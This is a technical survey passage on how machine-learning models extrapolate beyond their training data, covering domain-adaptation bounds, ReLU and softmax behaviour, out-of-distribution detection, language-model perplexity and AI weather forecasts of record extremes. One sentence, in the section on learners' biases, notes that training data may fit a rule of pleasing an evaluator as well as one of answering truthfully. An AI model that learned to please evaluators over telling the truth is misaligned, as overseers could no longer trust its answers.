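Estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from the target domain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of these labels would not need to adapt a rule from elsewhere. In their experiment on classifying product reviews as positive or negative, they assumed that $\lambda$ was negligible. That was reasonable because they knew, before looking at the data, that English words of praise and complaint mean much the same in reviews of books and of kitchenware.

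A more flexible class of rules does not remove the difficulty. If $H$ contains a rule that is correct everywhere, $\lambda$ is zero. But a class that flexible may also contain two rules that agree on every source input and disagree on every target input. Then $d_{H\Delta H}$ is 2, half of it is 1, and the bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most 100%.

A better algorithm cannot solve this problem either. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this with points spaced evenly along a line. The odd-numbered points are the source domain, all with label 0, and the even-numbered points are the target domain. The even points all have label 0 in one possible world and label 1 in another. A learner receives the same information in both worlds, and any answer it gives for an even point is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error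 rates on the even points in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so at least one of them must be 50% or more.

Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no point belongs to both domains, so no point changes its label. The new points also lie right between the old ones, so closeness to the training data is not enough by itself to determine their labels. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* also describes two tasks that look identical to the learner. With enough data, importance weighting cuts the error from 100% to almost zero in one task and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other.

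### Straight lines and repeating patterns

Extrapolation is possible when an assumption rules out enough alternatives. If the answer depends on one input and the relation is a straight line, two exact measurements determine the whole line. But almost any smooth curve looks straight in a narrow enough region. Between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, the sine differs from the line $y=x$ by less than 0.0002, but at $\pi$ the line gives about 3.14 and the sine is 0.

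Some relations become linear after a change of variables. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of a planet's orbital period is a linear function of the logarithms of its distance from its star and of the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues fitted this form to 1,881 planets that orbit within half the Earth's distance from the Sun, then tested it on 481 planets farther out. The average error was 3.8%. A neural network's error was 79% without the logarithms and still 61% with them, because even then it did not have to continue the relation as a straight line. The good result required both the logarithms and the linear model, and Kepler's law was the reason for choosing them.

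If a pattern repeats and its period is known, one full cycle of examples is enough to predict the rest. Cells read protein-coding DNA in groups of three letters, and Aguilar and colleagues built this period into a small model that distinguishes coding from non-coding DNA. They trained it on baker's yeast and tested it on other organisms. On the tuberculosis bacterium, it ranked a random coding stretch above a random non-coding one 72% of the time, compared with 46% for a model that had to learn its own way of encoding position. The latter model did much better on another yeast, at 82%.

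A wrong period can cause large errors and be hard to notice. On artificial periodic functions, Aguilar and colleagues set the frequency 10% too low, and the error outside the training region rose from 0.008 to 0.258. Inside the region, the wrong frequency gave a slightly smaller error than the right one. When four variables interacted, supplying the correct period for only some of them was worse than supplying none.

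### Smoothness strong enough to continue a function

Assuming that the function is smooth is not enough, since every $g_c$ has derivatives of all orders. A stronger assumption is that the function is *holomorphic*, meaning differentiable as a function of complex numbers. The exact values of such a function on any interval, however short, determine it everywhere it can be continued. This excludes every $g_c$ except the sine. But the sine and its Taylor polynomial are both holomorphic, so even with this assumption, an error of 0.007 in the data can become an error of hundreds a short distance away.

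Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, work out when one can keep such errors under control. Take training inputs between $-1$ and $1$ and suppose one wants predictions out to $\omega$ on either side. For polynomials of degree $n$, errors can grow by a factor of up to about

$$n\left(\omega+\sqrt{\omega^2-1}\right)^n$$

With $\omega=1.25$, the expression in brackets is 2, and the factor for degree 20 is about 21 million. A lower degree limits this growth, but predictions then improve much more slowly as data accumulates.

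The trade-off is milder for functions of very many variables if most of the variables have little effect. Adcock and colleagues prove that, for a class of such functions and with exact measurements, the error shrinks towards zero throughout a box larger than the training region as the number of examples grows. This holds even if every test input lies outside the training region. Bounds that add a measure of distance between the domains, like the one with $\lambda$ above, cannot give this result, because the distance stays the same as data is added. How far the box can extend depends on how smooth the function is.

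The assumption holds for the solutions of many differential equations in physics and engineering, where the inputs are quantities such as material properties. Adcock and colleagues call it a strong assumption, and their guarantees cover specially constructed networks, not those in common use. It fails if behaviour changes abruptly. For example, a material might melt just above the highest temperature in the training data, and no finite set of measurements below that temperature could rule this out.

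### Separate effects and helpful noise

Suppose a laboratory has tested two drugs at various doses, but never together. If their effects simply add, the single-drug results determine the effect of every combination:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=f(x_1,0)+f(0,x_2)-f(0,0)$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the doses. The formula assumes that the drugs do not strengthen or weaken each other, but whether they do is often what a doctor wants to know. Other ways of building an answer from known parts need a similar assumption. For example, to work out the energy of titanium dioxide from how titanium behaves in some compounds and oxygen in others, one must also know how their contributions combine.

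Random variation can sometimes provide the missing information. Most regression methods treat a response as $Y=g(X)+\eta$, where $\eta$ is noise added to the output of an unknown function $g$. If training inputs stop at 2, the responses then carry no information about $g$ beyond 2. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, consider the case in which the noise enters before the function:

$$Y=g(X+\eta)$$

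If $g$ cubes its argument, adding noise of $+1$ to an input of 2 produces 27, the value of $g$ at 3. Nobody observes the noise directly, but if $g$ always increases, the highest responses at a given input come from the highest noise values. Comparing the whole spread of responses at different inputs then reveals both the noise and the shape of $g$ beyond 2. An ordinary regression loses this information because it estimates only the average response.

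More noise helps because it reaches further beyond the training inputs. The method requires $g$ to be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, and the noise must be added to the input before $g$ is applied. If the noise enters elsewhere, the method extrapolates in a straight line in the quadratic models that Shen and Meinshausen analyse. They regard this as a useful baseline, and it is safer than an arbitrary continuation, but it can still be wrong.

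Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, combine additive effects with this kind of noise. Their model lets drugs interact, and they prove that under certain conditions, single-drug data determines the response to every combination. One condition is that the part of the response due to interactions always rises or always falls with the noise. The result covers only doses within the range tested for each drug, and the neural networks that Šola and colleagues use in practice do not enforce all the conditions in the proof.

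### Learners with useful biases

A common reply to the underdetermination argument is that every learner prefers some of the rules that fit the data to others. This preference, called an inductive bias, may suit the world well. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, suggest favouring functions that satisfy simple differential equations, as a form of Occam's razor. The sine satisfies $y''=-y$, while the simplest linear equation of this type for the Taylor polynomial sets its tenth derivative to zero. A learner with this preference would probably continue the training data as a sine.

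The reply does show that learners can succeed outside their training support, and it explains how. It also refutes a broader pessimism that people sometimes draw from the "no free lunch" theorems, by which all learners do equally well when averaged over every possible rule. Nothing suggests that every possible rule is equally common in the world, so a learner that favours the common kinds can do better than others. However, Aguilar and colleagues point out that their own result needs only two smooth candidates that the learner can represent, so assuming that the world is orderly gives no reason to prefer, for example, a sine over a polynomial.

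The reply also doesn't show that a learner's bias suits a particular task. TimesFM had the same bias when it continued the sine correctly and when it continued the polynomial as a sine. Its predictions alone gave no reason to trust one continuation more than the other. Such a reason could come from a physical theory, from labelled examples beyond the old boundary of the training data, or from the model's record on similar tasks. A good record is evidence, but using it means assuming that the new task resembles the earlier ones in the respects that matter. For tasks that no one can answer, there are no labels beyond the boundary, and the training data may fit both a rule of giving true answers and a rule of giving answers that please an evaluator.

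## What trained networks output outside their support

Infinitely many rules may fit the training data, but a trained network computes only one of them, so it gives a definite output for any input, however unfamiliar. That output depends on the network's components, how training changed them, and the random numbers it started from. Researchers understand this dependence best in small networks that turn a few numbers into one.

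### Why ReLU networks continue in a straight line

A neural network consists of layers of simple *units*. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds another number called a bias, and applies an *activation function* to the total. Much of the theory concerns the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$$

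The graph of a ReLU is two straight lines that meet at a bend. In a network with a single input $x$ and one layer of ReLU units, the output is a weighted sum of the units. Each unit's graph is flat on one side of its bend and sloped on the other, so the sum is a chain of straight pieces with at most one bend per unit. Training moves the bends and changes the slopes until the chain lies close to the data.

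In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained twelve-unit networks on $y=x^2$ between $-3$ and $3$. Increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150 raised the number of bends the network used only from 10 to 12, but the error fell about eightfold, mostly because the extra data put the bends in better places.

Training moves a bend only when this reduces the error on some training point. Beyond $x=3$ there are no training points, so nothing causes training to place a bend there, and the last straight piece continues indefinitely. In an idealized case, the network matches the parabola's height of 9 and slope of 6 at $x=3$. From there on it predicts

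$$\hat y=9+6(x-3)=6x-9.$$

At $x=10$ the prediction is 51, but the correct value is 100. At $x=30$ it is 171, and the correct value is 900.

Any chain with finitely many bends must end in a straight line, but this could in principle happen only very far from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove that it happens quickly. Take a ReLU network $f$ with two layers of weights and any number of inputs, trained to minimize squared error, and choose any direction $v$ from the origin. As the distance $t$ in that direction grows, a further step $h$ changes the output in proportion to $h$:

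$$f\big((t+h)v\big)-f(tv)\to\beta_v h$$

The constant $\beta_v$ depends on the direction and the training data. The difference between the slope and $\beta_v$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps, which make training equivalent to *kernel regression*, a method whose predictions are weighted sums of similarities to the training examples. But Xu and colleagues saw the same behaviour in ordinary networks of many depths and widths. When they fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, R² was always above 0.99.

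These networks therefore fail on most curved functions, and in the experiments they failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots. They can succeed when the correct rule is linear, but only with suitable training data. A second theorem shows that if the support contains a connected region that reaches out from the origin in every direction, such as a box around the origin, the predictions converge to the correct ones everywhere as the number of examples grows. In the experiments, errors outside the training region were much larger when one input was constant in training or some inputs were always negative.

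Ordinary linear regression can be trained on positive inputs alone, because the fitted line also determines the predictions for negative ones. A ReLU network can bend at zero and have a different slope on each side, so it needs examples from both sides. Xu and colleagues suggest that this need may be one reason misleading correlations harm image classifiers. The training data may lack some combinations of animal and background, such as cows on beaches.

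A ReLU network can also extrapolate correctly when the true rule has corners, if the training data include all of them. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network trained on the absolute value $|x|$, over an interval that includes the corner at zero, continues it almost perfectly in both directions. A network that learned only three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth would continue the last slope and miss the other 47 teeth.

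A network can extrapolate some nonlinear tasks if its designer builds in the nonlinear step. For example, the shortest distance to a town can be found by adding, for each neighbouring town, the shortest distance to that neighbour and the length of the road from there, then taking the smallest total. If a graph neural network has a built-in minimum operation, its trained parts only have to learn the addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues report that graph networks with suitable built-in operations and suitable training data predicted well on graphs with sizes and distances not seen in training. Someone had to know which operation the task required, as with the logarithms in Kepler's law.

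### Other activation functions and normalization

Rocha and colleagues also trained 64-unit networks with other activation functions on the parabola. The *sigmoid* is flat at both ends, so every unit's output settles at a constant far from the data. The sigmoid network's output kept rising beyond the edge of the training region, where the parabola's height is 9, and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

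GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use. Each GELU unit is nearly flat on one side and rises on the other. The trained network's output grew without limit on both sides because 34 of its units rose to the right and 30 to the left. At $x=200$ and $x=-200$, its outputs were about 1,100 and 1,180, while the correct value is 40,000. The output also grew without limit on both sides in 14 of 15 further networks. In the exception, all the units rose in the same direction.

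Xu and colleagues had found that networks extrapolate well when the activation function resembles the target function. Units that square their input could extrapolate a quadratic, but only in a two-layer network, because four layers produce higher powers. This finding is of little use when the target's shape is unknown.

Many modern networks also contain *layer normalization*, which subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their spread, separately for each input. If every number in an input becomes 1,000 times larger, the values in the first layer grow by about the same factor, and the division cancels the growth. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that one such step anywhere in the network keeps the output within a fixed bound, however far the input lies from the data. They also prove that without it, some training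 sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. Both results apply to infinitely wide networks and concern the average over their random starting weights. In experiments with small networks, the outputs levelled off soon after the training data ended, and the position of the normalization step made little difference.

Bounding a network's output can prevent accidents. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose network sets voltages from camera images. Without a bound, the network could output an extreme voltage when the scene is brighter than any in training. But a bounded output can still be wrong. The normalized networks levelled off even when the correct function was a straight line, which a plain ReLU network is well suited to continue. The guarantee also depends on the training process, because a network with layer normalization can have weights that fit the training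 data perfectly and still produce unbounded outputs.

### Rising confidence and constant guesses

A classifier computes a score $f_k$ for each class $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_r e^{f_r}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's *confidence*, which depends only on the gaps between the scores. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying all the numbers in almost any input by a large enough factor brings the confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. Far enough out, each score follows a straight line, and the gaps between lines with different slopes keep growing. With two classes and a gap equal to the distance $t$, the confidence is 73% at $t=1$, 99.3% at $t=5$ and 99.995% at $t=10$. The theorem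 requires only that no two classes have exactly the same slopes, which Hein and colleagues expect of any normally trained network.

Engineers often correct overconfidence by dividing all the scores by a constant, the *temperature*. With a temperature of 10, confidence in the example would reach 99.3% at $t=50$ instead of $t=5$, but it would still approach 100%. A rule that withholds low-confidence answers would not catch these inputs either. By contrast, each unit in a *radial basis function* network responds only to inputs near one training point, so the network assigns almost equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

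Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, seem to find the opposite. They report that as inputs become less familiar, predictions often move toward the best constant guess. This is the single output that would give the lowest average training error if the network had to ignore its input:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}}=\arg\min_f \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L(f,y_i)$$

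Here the $y_i$ are the training labels and $\mathcal L$ is the error measure. If 70% of the training pictures show cats and 30% show dogs, a classifier's best constant guess is 70% cat and 30% dog. For a network that predicts a number and minimizes squared error, the best constant guess is the average label.

Kang and colleagues found this pattern on eight datasets. Their unfamiliar inputs included noisy photographs, sketches in place of photographs, and, for a small language model, product reviews. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a separate simple model to distinguish the new inputs from the training inputs. The more easily this model could tell them apart, the closer the original network's predictions were to the constant.

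Kang and colleagues also examined networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to find the cause. The weights in the later layers respond strongly only to certain patterns of activity, which training inputs tend to produce. Unfamiliar inputs produce them less, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases mostly determine the output. When they removed the signal at a late layer, the output was close to the best constant guess. They found exceptions, such as *adversarial* inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors, and they do not claim to know exactly when networks behave this way.

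The two results are compatible because the inputs become unfamiliar in different ways. Hein's theorem is about inputs that are scaled up without limit. In Kang's experiments, the content of the inputs changes, but pixel values stay within their normal range. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, since a pixel has a maximum brightness.

A single network can show both behaviours. In a two-class ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles both scores. If the gap between the scores is 10 for a typical training picture but only 0.1 for an unfamiliar one of similar brightness, the network's confidence is 99.995% for the first and 52.5% for the second, close to an even guess. Multiplying every pixel value in the unfamiliar picture by 100 raises its gap to 10 and its confidence to 99.995%.

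Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of network. They expect unlimited growth in networks that predict a number without normalization, and constant guesses in networks with many inputs and bounded or normalized outputs. This explanation is reasonable for predicted numbers but incomplete for classifiers. A classifier's probabilities can't exceed 1, but it can still be almost certain and wrong, so how the input changes also matters.

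The training objective determines how cautious a network's constant guess is. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the points it would get for each choice in a task where a correct class gained 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. With ten equally common classes, naming any one class scores $0.1\times1-0.9\times4=-3.5$ points on average, so a network that falls back on averages will abstain. This network abstained more often as the pictures became less familiar, while an ordinary classifier never abstained.

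When a network predicts a number, the average can also look deceptively plausible. A storm-forecasting model that fell back on the average would predict moderate winds for a record storm. Rocha and colleagues consider such an error more dangerous in some respects than an obviously absurd output.

### Weights that training never changed

A more general account looks at which weights the training examples affect. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, build on a formula that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos published in 2020. For a network trained in very small steps from time 0 to time $T$, the output for a new input $x$ is

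$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\int_0^T K_t(x,x_n)\,e_n(t)\,dt.$$

- $f_0(x)$ is the output before training, which comes from the random starting weights.
- $e_n(t)$ is the rate at which the error on training example $n$ changes with the network's output for it. It sets the direction and size of the correction.
- $K_t(x,x_n)$ is the *gradient kernel*. It measures how much a change in the weights that corrects the output for $x_n$ also changes the output for $x$.

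If the kernel between $x$ and every training example stays zero throughout training, the output for $x$ never changes from its random starting value. The kernel can be near zero for two inputs that look similar and large for two that look different. Guo and colleagues extend the formula to the methods engineers use in practice, which train on random batches of examples. They also prove that the error left after training lies almost entirely in parts of the target function that the kernel cannot reach.

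They illustrate this with a network of six ReLU units and the target $y=2x+1$, using training inputs from 0 to 1.98. Five units started with their bends at 1 and the sixth with its bend at 2. The sixth unit's output was zero for every training input, so training never changed its weights. For inputs above 2, the unit switches on and adds its untrained slope to the network's output. The test error stayed higher than in a network with all six bends inside the training region. The last linear piece therefore doesn't always continue unchanged beyond the training region, because random starting weights can leave a bend there.

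In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and plotted the gradients for all ten digits in two dimensions. The familiar digits formed separate clusters, but 5 to 9 did not. They also trained a network on all ten handwritten digits and tested it on printed ones. Accuracy tended to be higher where the gradients resembled those of the training digits. These experiments fit the explanation, but they do not test the theorems directly, because the theory assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

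### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A *seed* is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing it usually makes little difference to a network's score on ordinary tests, but it can make a large difference when the inputs shift. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues demonstrated this underdetermination in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) by training networks that differed only in their seeds. For example, networks that graded eye disease from photographs of the retina scored about equally well on ordinary tests, but their accuracy varied much more on pictures from a type of camera that was absent from training.

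*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used such disagreements to estimate accuracy on shifted data without labelling it. The paper measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer, which requires no correct labels. On many benchmarks, the relationship between agreement on ordinary inputs and agreement on shifted inputs was nearly the same as the relationship between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy on shifted inputs. The method works only where the two accuracies are closely related.

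Networks trained with different random seeds can also agree on wrong predictions. Rocha and colleagues trained an *ensemble*, a group of networks whose predictions are compared or averaged, on a function that falls with the square of the distance from the origin. Beyond the training range, the typical disagreement between the networks was only 9% of their error. They agreed because of their shared design. All of them used ReLU units, and their predictions continued in straight lines in much the same direction.

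### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An engineer who can't trust a network's output on unfamiliar inputs may still hope to detect those inputs and withhold the answer. The simplest warning sign is low confidence. Kang and colleagues cite work by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel in which classifiers were usually less confident on unfamiliar inputs, which made confidence a surprisingly good detector. However, Hein's theorem shows that detection based on confidence can fail completely.

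Hein and colleagues tried to make confidence a better detector of unfamiliar inputs by training networks on noise as well as real pictures. They trained the networks to give every class equal probability on each noise image, and on the most confidently classified variation that a search could find near it. This lowered confidence on noise and on pictures from unrelated datasets. However, someone has to choose the noise in advance, and success on some unfamiliar pictures does not guarantee success on others.

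Ensemble disagreement and distance from the training data are two other common signals. Rocha and colleagues tested both on the function $\sin(x^2+y^2)$, using training points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin and test points up to 4 units away. The function stays between $-1$ and 1, but the average error of a six-network ensemble on the distant points was above 4. The networks' disagreement underestimated their error by a factor of about four.

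Because the sine repeats, 56.3% of the distant points have the same correct value as some point in the training region. A search over short formulas recovered $\sin(x^2+y^2)$ from the training data and predicted the values at those points almost exactly. Yet these points were farther from the training data on average than the other distant points, and the ensemble's predictions disagreed more about them. Distance and disagreement therefore both rated these points as more uncertain, even though the training data was enough to predict their values.

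Rocha and colleagues count a refusal to answer at these points as a false alarm. But the ensemble was badly wrong on both groups of points, so a warning against trusting its output would have been right every time. Distance from the data can help judge a particular network's answer, as it did in Bonnasse-Gahot's image experiments, but it can't show whether another method could find the answer. The formula search also depended on having the right functions available. Without sine, its best formulas fitted the training data much less well, which at least made the failure visible.

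Another approach, the *likelihood* method, is to train a model of the inputs themselves and flag any input to which it gives a low probability. This can fail because, as Hein and colleagues note, such models can give high probabilities to inputs unlike anything in their training data. In the best-known example, from *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018), models trained on the photographs in CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs.

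*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that a detector trained only on familiar inputs can't approach the best possible performance for every kind of unfamiliar input that might appear, unless one restricts the possibilities. One obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a detector trains on scans from one hospital and must flag scans from any other, and some scans could have come from either. If another hospital sends many of these ambiguous scans, the best detector flags them, and if it sends none, the best detector accepts them. The training data is identical in both cases, so no training method can produce the best detector for both.

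Detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions, such as when the set of possible inputs is finite and familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. With enough data, a sufficiently flexible detector can then learn every familiar input and flag the rest. Digital pictures form a finite set, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures, so nobody could collect all the familiar ones. The theorems do not rule out detectors that work well for a particular kind of unfamiliar input, but an engineer who relies on one needs a reason to expect inputs of that kind.

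### Internal signals and written answers in language models

An internal measure of how unfamiliar a prompt is to a language model can differ from what the model's output expresses. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 318 million parameters entirely on classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. They then measured the model's *perplexity* on various prompts. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the words in a text. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it had 30 equally likely options.

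| Prompt | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Real historical event | 31 |
| Invented historical event | 75 |
| Real figure or event with an invented deed | 133 |
| General classical Chinese | 229 |
| English text | 28,129 |

The model's perplexity was about 2.4 times as high for invented events as for real ones, but its answers did not become more hesitant on unfamiliar topics. Asked what Bitcoin was, it produced a fluent passage about the jade used in ancient court ritual. Phrases such as "I do not know" appeared in 8.3% of its answers to familiar questions and 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to a convention of the old texts, in which officials often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer. They treat the difference as only suggestive, because it comes from seven successive stages of a single training run.

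The comparison included this model, four English models and three Japanese ones. Perplexity was higher for invented history in all but the two smallest Japanese models. None of the eight expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions.

The perplexity of a prompt measures how unusual its wording is, so it is only indirect evidence of whether the answer will be wrong. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap in perplexity between real and invented events to factual knowledge, and they checked that the full text of the real prompts hardly ever occurred in the training data. However, a phrase from one of the real prompts occurred 40 times, while key phrases from two invented ones never occurred, so familiar phrases may explain part of the gap. The table also shows that perplexity would be a poor detector on its own, because any cut-off high enough to accept typical general prompts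 would also accept typical invented history, which uses many stock phrases.

The results on straight-line continuation, activation functions and gradient kernels come mainly from small networks with numerical inputs or from theory about very wide networks, and they apply only in part to large language models. A prompt is a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words from a fixed list), so it can't be multiplied by 100 as a number can. Normalization inside these models also limits how far their internal values can grow. Rocha and colleagues argue that language models have the same limits as small networks because they contain the same kind of layers. But Rocha and colleagues restrict their claim about unlimited growth to networks that predict numbers without normalization, which excludes typical language models.

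The constant-guess result doesn't carry over directly either. For a model that predicts the next token, the best constant guess is the overall frequency of each token, and text drawn from those frequencies would be gibberish. But the passage about jade was fluent and in a familiar style. Its resemblance to the small networks' failures is more general, since nothing in the output showed that the input was unfamiliar.

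None of the eight models had more than 1.6 billion parameters or had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Current assistants are far larger and have had such training, so they may express doubt more appropriately. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Stephanie Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to state its confidence in its answers. Its stated confidence matched its accuracy well on questions like those used in fine-tuning and moderately well on different kinds. Both the fine-tuning and the testing required questions with known answers.

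## Forecasting weather with no precedent in the record

Researchers can check weather forecasts within days against measurements from around the world. Some of the measured weather exceeds everything in the historical record, so they can score many predictions about unprecedented situations, usually by running a model on past years that its training data didn't include.

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into cells and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture in short time steps. The equations stay the same when a temperature breaks the record. A learned model is a neural network that takes the state of the global atmosphere and outputs the state 6 or 12 hours later. Feeding the output back in extends the forecast. The network learns this step from decades of past weather, usually from ERA5, a *reanalysis* (a reconstruction that combines observations with a physical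 model). It runs thousands of times faster than a physics-based model, but, as *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out, it still depends on physical models for its training data and generally for its starting conditions.

### Removing the strongest storms from training

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a learned model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. A "gray swan" is an event physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. The researchers created one artificially by training the FourCastNet model on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, after deleting every moment when the air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all hurricanes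 and typhoons in Categories 3 to 5, the top three of five.

The deletion removed a quarter of the training data. To check that the smaller training set wasn't the problem, the researchers trained another version with a random quarter of the data removed but every strong storm kept. They trained five networks of each version from different random starting weights and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

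One of these was Hurricane Lee in 2023. In an article for SIAM News, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues give its lowest pressure in ERA5 as 960 hPa. Almost all forecasts from networks trained with strong storms went below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without them showed Lee weakening at first, and none fell below 980 hPa in five days. The other storms showed the same pattern. Even when a forecast started after a storm had passed the 988 hPa threshold, the networks trained without strong storms predicted that it would weaken towards the range of their training data. A few of their forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

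The output gave no sign that the networks trained without strong storms were underestimating the intensity of Category 5 storms, so a coastal town relying on their forecasts would have prepared for a moderate storm. These networks did about as well as the others on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms.

These networks' training data included low pressure in many deep storms from outside the tropics, but those storms didn't help. Sun and colleagues explain that storms outside the tropics draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing moisture, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two.

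Strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. Two further versions of FourCastNet were each trained without strong storms from one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Each version correctly predicted that all the test storms in that ocean would intensify, and it forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. Both were still less accurate than the version trained on all the data, perhaps because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, though, they were about as accurate as that version.

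Physical inconsistency doesn't explain the failure. Near the centre of a cyclone, the force from the pressure difference should roughly balance the forces from rotation. FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance within about 200 km of the centre, but so did those of the fully trained version, which handled strong storms fairly well.

This result covers one model and one kind of event, although Sun and colleagues expect similar models to behave the same way. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a different result for StormGen, a model that generates rainstorms. Its training excluded the 96 most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, yet it still generated storms beyond that boundary. However, StormGen was instructed to produce an extreme type of storm, while FourCastNet had to predict one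 from the weather alone.

### Rain in Dubai

In April 2024, Dubai had about 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km across. The highest such total in the training data for that area was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted over 50 mm five days ahead. GraphCast predicted over 40 mm eight days ahead. A third model, FuXi, got the timing and place right but predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead.

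Sun and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the successes. *Extrapolation*, which they use in a narrower sense, means generalizing from weaker rain in the same place. *Translocation* means generalizing from storms of the same kind that were at least as strong but happened elsewhere. The Dubai storm was an *extratropical cyclone*, the type that forms where warm and cold air meet, and the training data contained many such storms with at least as much rain at similar latitudes. They call the Dubai storm a *regional* gray swan. A *global* gray swan would be stronger than any similar event anywhere in the training data.

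To test for translocation, the researchers trained GraphCast further on data that capped rain from similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm in 12 hours. They left the data for Dubai unchanged. The forecast for the 2024 storm then dropped to slightly above 30 mm. The model still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly, and its accuracy on global weather barely changed.

This shows that the forecast depended on rainfall data from other places. But capping the rain replaces true values with false ones, which teaches the network that storms of this kind never bring more than 30 mm. A network that applied one rule everywhere would then predict too little rain in Dubai, even if it could have extrapolated correctly from weaker storms. Deleting the strong storms and training from scratch, as in the cyclone experiment, would avoid this problem, but Sun and colleagues say it would be too expensive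 for GraphCast.

They also looked for signs of extrapolation and found none. They examined the five wettest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023, each of which brought at least 90 mm. GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm five days ahead, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. A model that underpredicts storms within its training range seems unlikely to do well on storms beyond that range.

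Some of this shortfall comes from smoothing. Networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail, and heavy rain is concentrated in small areas. FuXi's forecast for Dubai rose from about 25 mm five days ahead to 44 mm one day ahead. The storm was equally rare at both lead times, so rarity alone can't explain the low five-day forecast.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Single storms may be unrepresentative, so *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) covers every heat, cold and wind record broken on land outside Antarctica in 2020. A value counted as a record if it went beyond anything in the ERA5 dataset from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. With each grid cell and time counted separately, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The paper compares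 the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

Across all weather, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. On record-breaking events, HRES was better at almost every forecast length, especially in short forecasts. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if the forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit. HRES's error on cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew, and it underestimated extreme heat and wind only slightly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

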